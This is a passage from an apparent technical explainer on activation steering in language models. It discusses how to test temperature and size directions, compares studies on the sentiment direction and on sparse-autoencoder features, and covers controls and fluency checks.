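The calculation leaves out the rescaling that models apply to the final activation before computing the scores. Because this rescaling brings the activation to a standard size, a very large αv mostly reduces h's share of it, and the effect levels off. More importantly, researchers usually steer at earlier layers, and the calculation leaves out the layers in between. Those layers can amplify the added vector, cancel it or pass it on to other tokens, and what they do may depend on the sentence.

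The calculation also shows that a change in one word is weak evidence that a direction represents size. At the last layer, adding u_large − u_small always makes "large" more likely relative to "small", even in a model that represents nothing about the size of boxes. A change in what the model writes about the consequences of size would be stronger evidence, for example if it now writes that the box won't fit in the car.

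### What a convincing test needs

Suppose a researcher adds a temperature vector while a model is writing about soup, and the model describes the soup as hotter. Subtracting the vector should then make the described soup colder. A vector for emphatic language might also turn "warm" into "scalding" when added, but subtracting it would make the description blander without making the soup colder.

Half a step, (1.5, −1.5), can distinguish a signed line from two independent detectors, while a full step turns cold into hot in both cases. On the signed line, half a step moves cold from (−1.5, 1.5) to (0, 0), which is lukewarm. With two detectors, it moves cold from (0, 3) to (1.5, 1.5), where both are half active, and the model might describe hot soup on a cold day or contradict itself instead of describing lukewarm soup.

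Steering should be tested on new prompts, since a vector can fit peculiarities of the sentences used to compute it. The researcher also has to check what else changes, such as the size of a bowl described in the text, the mood of the text and the answers to unrelated questions.

Random vectors of the same length remain a necessary control, but they can also degrade a model's output. In the preprint *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that long random vectors reduced the variety of Qwen3-1.7B's vocabulary by about a third. It is therefore more useful to compare how often feature vectors and random vectors produce the specific change of interest. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the vectors of three features at once, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless placeholder codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 answers for random vectors that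 distorted the activations by a similar amount.

Finally, the text has to remain fluent, because a model that only repeats "hot" would do well on a count of temperature words. The usual automatic checks look for very short answers and endlessly repeated words or characters, so they can miss other kinds of broken text. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conditions, these checks flagged none of 96 answers, but only 12 of the 96 had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase. Without steering, 89 of 96 did.

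Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a combination of settings as a failure if its answers were on average more than twice as long as normal. When the researchers added the average activation of their training sentences, 58% of combinations failed, compared with 30% when they first subtracted a neutral average from it. The true failure rates could be higher, since a text can be repetitive without being long.

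### The sentiment direction

Sentiment is a useful precedent because it also has two poles. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They used template film reviews in which an adjective and a verb were both positive or both negative. Five methods, including the difference in means, gave similar directions from the activations at the adjectives. The cos similarities between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

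To test whether the model used the direction, they patched only the component of an activation along it, taking the new value from a review with the opposite sentiment:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + (h_other · v)v

Unlike adding αv, patching always takes the new component from real text, so the researcher can't choose an unnaturally large value. The score is how far the patch moved the model's preference between positive and negative words, where 100% means that the preference reversed and was as strong as before. The table gives the best results across layers in Pythia-1.4B, for new template reviews and for phrases from real film reviews.

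| Direction | Template reviews: movement | Template reviews: reversed | Real reviews: movement | Real reviews: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Trained to reverse the answer | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The trained direction is the one that best reversed the model's answers on the training templates, so its success on other templates is unsurprising. Its success on real reviews is more impressive, because the difference in means lost most of its ability to reverse answers there, even though the templates and reviews were both about films.

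As in Cacioli's experiment, the random direction is a lenient control, because two activations hardly differ along it and patching it changes very little. A stricter test would shift the activation in a random direction by as much as the sentiment patch does.

In the best-known result, ablating the sentiment direction at every token cut the model's accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, according to the workshop version of *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024). Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. The starting accuracy was probably 100% because of how the examples were chosen. For the patching tests, at least, Tigges and colleagues kept only examples that the model already classified correctly, which excluded 17%.

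Ablating the sentiment direction at commas alone reduced accuracy to 82%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must be storing information there about the words that came before. If it stores temperature information the same way, some of the information in "The soup had been on the stove for an hour, so" may be stored at the comma, and steering only at "soup" would leave that part unchanged.

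The evidence that the sentiment direction captures degrees of sentiment is weaker than the evidence that it separates positive from negative. Tigges and colleagues started from an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and remained mostly coherent, but the test used one prompt and steered only toward negative sentiment. When they sorted ordinary words by their projection onto the direction, the middle of the range was mostly neutral words, with no gradual transition through mildly positive and mildly negative ones.

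A word's projection onto the direction changes with context. In GPT-2 small, the projection at "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. With the direction computed from the difference in means, the sign changed in 89% of 27 such examples. Projecting "not hot" onto a temperature direction might likewise give a wrong reading in an early layer and a better one in a later layer.

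Heinzerling and Inui (2024) extended this kind of intervention to numeric attributes. Shifting activations along a direction changed the values a model gave for attributes such as a person's year of birth. Birth year is more like size than sentiment is, because it has exact values, but it has no opposite poles.

### Steering hot, cold, big and small

Braun's thesis has a diagram in which objects grow steadily larger along a size direction, next to a similar one for sentiment. The size diagram illustrates what the linear representation hypothesis predicts and is not a measurement.

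In the preprint *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested steering on size and temperature. The experiment covered 25 pairs of answers, such as "hot" and "cold", with roughly 90 prompts per answer. For each pair, Billa chose one answer as the target and subtracted the mean activation on the other answer's prompts from the mean activation on the target's prompts. Adding the resulting vector while the model processes the other answer's prompts should make the target more likely.

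Billa also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights directly to the activations at each layer, and counted how often the correct answer ranked first. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B, at the best layer for each measure.

| Pair | Correct answer ranked first | Rise in the target's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 41.1% | 19.8 |
| solid / liquid | 21.0% | 14.6 |
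| hot / cold | 10.8% | 2.4 |
| big / small | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| fast / slow | 7.4% | 0.5 |
| hard / soft | 6.2% | 1.7 |
| loud / quiet | 1.1% | 0.0 |
| heavy / light | 0.6% | 0.4 |

The effects for hot–cold and big–small are very small, and the evidence for them is weak. Billa steered each pair toward only one answer and did not test the opposite sign. The steered prompts were also among those used to determine the vector, and the preprint reports no comparison with random vectors of equal length. Picking the best of 26 layers also tends to inflate a small effect. The figures need some caution too, since the preprint gives the effect for "he" and "she" as 15.1 points in one place and 1.2 in another.

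But the results are also poor evidence that Gemma lacks a direction for size or temperature. Even at the best layer, the correct answer ranked first in only about a tenth of the hot–cold prompts. If many other words fit a prompt, a vector could shift the model far toward heat without making "hot" much more likely.

Billa uses the same last-layer calculation to explain why some vectors work. A vector should raise a word's probability if its dot product with that word's output weights is high. In three models, this dot product had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the actual effect, so it is a fair guide even though it ignores the later layers. The logit-lens score did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.86 in Gemma, but some of that correlation comes from pairs that scored about zero on both measures. Among the twelve pairs with a logit-lens score above 10%, the correlation was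 only 0.52.

Reading a property was much easier than steering with it. In five larger sets of prompts, including arithmetic and days of the week, trained probes could tell prompts for the target answer from the rest more than 93% of the time at every layer. Steering had no effect at early layers and almost none at the middle layer. It worked only in late layers, where the output weights could already pick out the answer. A vector that works only in those layers may do little more than make one word more likely.

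Steering may also fail because the training examples give different directions. In his thesis, Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering often works on average but has no effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others. He found it more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of training examples pointed the same way, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering vector.

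Suppose the activation for hot minus the activation for cold is (1, 0) for both soup and tea. The steering vector is the average of these differences, (1, 0), and adding it to the activation for cold soup gives the activation for hot soup. If the differences are instead (1, 2) for soup and (1, −2) for tea, the average is still (1, 0), but the cosine between each difference and the average is only about 0.45. Adding the average to the activation for cold soup leaves it 2 units from the activation for hot soup. The steering vector is the same in both cases, so the problem is visible only in the individual differences. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

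He also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Two temperature vectors could therefore have a low cosine similarity and still have similar effects.

### A thousand pairs of opposites

The largest test of opposite signs is in the preprint *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about each pole, with matching stories sharing the same setup. The vector for each pair was the difference in means between the two sets. The pairs are mostly traits and behaviours, so the results apply more to two-ended concepts in general than to physical scales.

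They steered instruction-trained models from three families, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with 1,035 of the pairs. Each pair had 24 prompts on its theme that favoured neither pole. The added vector was

α × (typical activation length at that layer) × v

with v scaled to length 1 and α set to 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. At 0.5, the push is half as long as a typical activation. They used v for one pole and −v for the other, and tried every layer in the middle third of each model.

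Automated judges rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying relevant to the prompt and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/expression + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so an answer that expressed the concept perfectly but was gibberish would score zero. The average score at each model's best combination of layer and strength was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. A broad range of middle layers worked.

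This is good evidence that vectors from stories can steer a model's answers to quite different prompts. It is weaker evidence about whether steering works equally well toward both poles, because each average combines both signs. An average of 1.24 could come from equal scores, or from 1.88 for one pole and 0.60 for the other.

One of their examples shows how such a gap could arise. They asked Llama whether people can change their economic circumstances, and steered its answer between hardiness and helplessness. Without steering, the answer was already about hard work and determination. Adding the vector produced more on that theme, while subtracting it produced a bleak answer about people stuck where they started. Subtracting the vector changed the answer more visibly because the unsteered answer was already near the hardiness pole.

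Differences between the experiments may explain why Scherbakov and colleagues succeeded at middle layers where Billa did not. Billa measured one word immediately after the prompt, while Scherbakov and colleagues added the vector at every token of answers several sentences long, so it could affect the later layers many times. They also scaled the vector to the typical activation length. Billa added the difference between averages without rescaling it, and that difference may be short at layers where the answer has hardly formed. A failure to change one word at a middle layer is therefore weak evidence against a direction there.

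Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how many examples a direction needs. With 8 stories per pole, vectors separated new stories well, with median AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93, but two vectors made from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose above 0.9 with 128 stories per pole and above 0.99 with 500. A temperature vector made from a handful of sentences might therefore classify new sentences correctly but point in a rather arbitrary direction, which would affect steering and any comparison with a size vector.

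Some researchers define a direction by a pair of concepts rather than a single concept, because contrasting the same concept with a different opposite can give a different vector. Hot minus cold could therefore differ from hot minus lukewarm.

### When one pole seems weaker

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report what looks like a large difference between the poles of sentiment in the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B. They added the difference in means, positive minus negative, and measured the share of prompts on which steering moved the answer further toward the prompt's own pole. This win ratio was 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones.

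These figures don't show that negative sentiment is harder to steer. The vector pushes toward the positive pole, so a low win ratio on negative prompts is what a working vector should produce. The results for the reversed vector make this clear:

| Vector added | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |

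To compare the poles fairly, each push should be scored on prompts from its own pole. The positive push scored 0.64 on positive prompts and the negative push scored 0.72 on negative prompts, so if anything the negative pole did slightly better. With 25 prompts per pole, as in the paper's smaller test sets, that gap would be two prompts.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present the figures as a drawback of single vectors, because they want to strengthen whichever sentiment a prompt favours. Their alternative, a conceptor, is a matrix that preserves the dimensions in which sentiment sentences vary most and shrinks the others. It reached 0.76 on positive prompts and 0.48 on negative ones. They call this balanced, but changes unrelated to sentiment would give about 0.5, so the conceptor had no clear effect on the negative prompts.

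In most of their other tests, they compare conceptors with a vector that is the average of both poles minus a neutral average. In the example with the box, that would be the topic vector, which makes both "large" and "small" more likely. Its poor results are therefore little evidence about vectors that run from one pole to the other.

Real differences between the poles are possible, for example if a model has an independent detector for each. To test for this, a researcher could start from lukewarm descriptions, steer equally far in both directions and compare the changes in log odds. Starting from hot or cold descriptions would bias the comparison toward one direction.

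### Labels that don't match effects

Researchers can also steer by adding the decoder vector of a single sparse autoencoder feature. The feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most, but the effect of steering depends on the decoder vector and the later layers. A label that accurately describes when the feature is active may therefore still misdescribe the effect of adding its vector.

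Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Adding its vector at a strength of +500, about a third of the typical activation length, reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%. The share should have risen if the feature controlled disclaimers. The model wrote in a contemplative, philosophical voice, but only 12 of 96 answers at this strength passed the stricter fluency test. At −500 the share of answers with a disclaimer also fell, but only to 72.9%.

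A feature in the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner example. Its label also covers disclaimers, along with comparisons between AI and humans. Subtracting its vector at a strength of 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as normal. Speaking as "we" is not the opposite of a disclaimer, so subtracting the vector didn't move the answers toward the other pole of any obvious scale.

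A feature that is active on "scalding" and "boiling" could similarly produce warnings about burns when added, and something unrelated to cold when subtracted. Testing a single steering strength might not reveal this. For another Qwen feature, whose activating texts were about humans creating art, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at a strength of −1,000 to 98.6% at +500. For a third, labelled as metaphysical questions, the same share fell to 1.4% at +1,000, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength were repeated words or nonsense, which would look like a change of subject without a fluency check.

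These examples show that a feature's label can fail to match its effect, but not how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further case with coherent text. They attribute this to the model losing its fluency before steering was strong enough to change its style.

### From soup to weather

A direction for temperature in general should carry over from one kind of object to another. Billa's experiment doesn't test this, because it applied each vector to the prompts the vector came from. The closest evidence concerns other concepts. The sentiment direction of Tigges and colleagues carried over from adjectives to verbs within the templates, but much less well from templates to real reviews. The vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues carried over from stories to answers. They also separated the poles almost perfectly in languages left out of the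 training stories, with median AUROCs of at least 0.997, although this tested reading rather than steering.

A direct test for temperature would fit one vector on soup and another on weather, then apply each to both subjects. Suppose the soup vector raises the log odds of "hot" against "cold" by 2.0 for soup and 0.5 for weather, while the weather vector raises them by 1.8 for weather. On weather, the soup vector then has 0.5/1.8, or 28%, of the weather vector's effect. Dividing by 1.8 is fairer than dividing by 2.0 because weather may be harder to steer than soup.

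Even complete transfer could be misleading in late layers. The output weights for "hot" are the same in sentences about soup and weather, so any vector that promotes the word will work for both. The test should therefore include prompts whose answers depend on temperature without naming it. For example, a model steered toward heat should describe people blowing on their soup or leaving their coats at home.

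Temperature units allow a similar check. Adding a vector fitted on "cold" and "hot" should raise the thermometer reading a model gives, by 1.8 times as many degrees in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. If the reading rises by the same number of degrees in both units, the vector is probably acting on the numerals. Thermometer readings may be a poor source for the vector itself, since the vectors that Cowley, Lau and colleagues built from them steered much less well than those for water. Fitting the vector on words and using the thermometer only to measure the result would avoid that problem.
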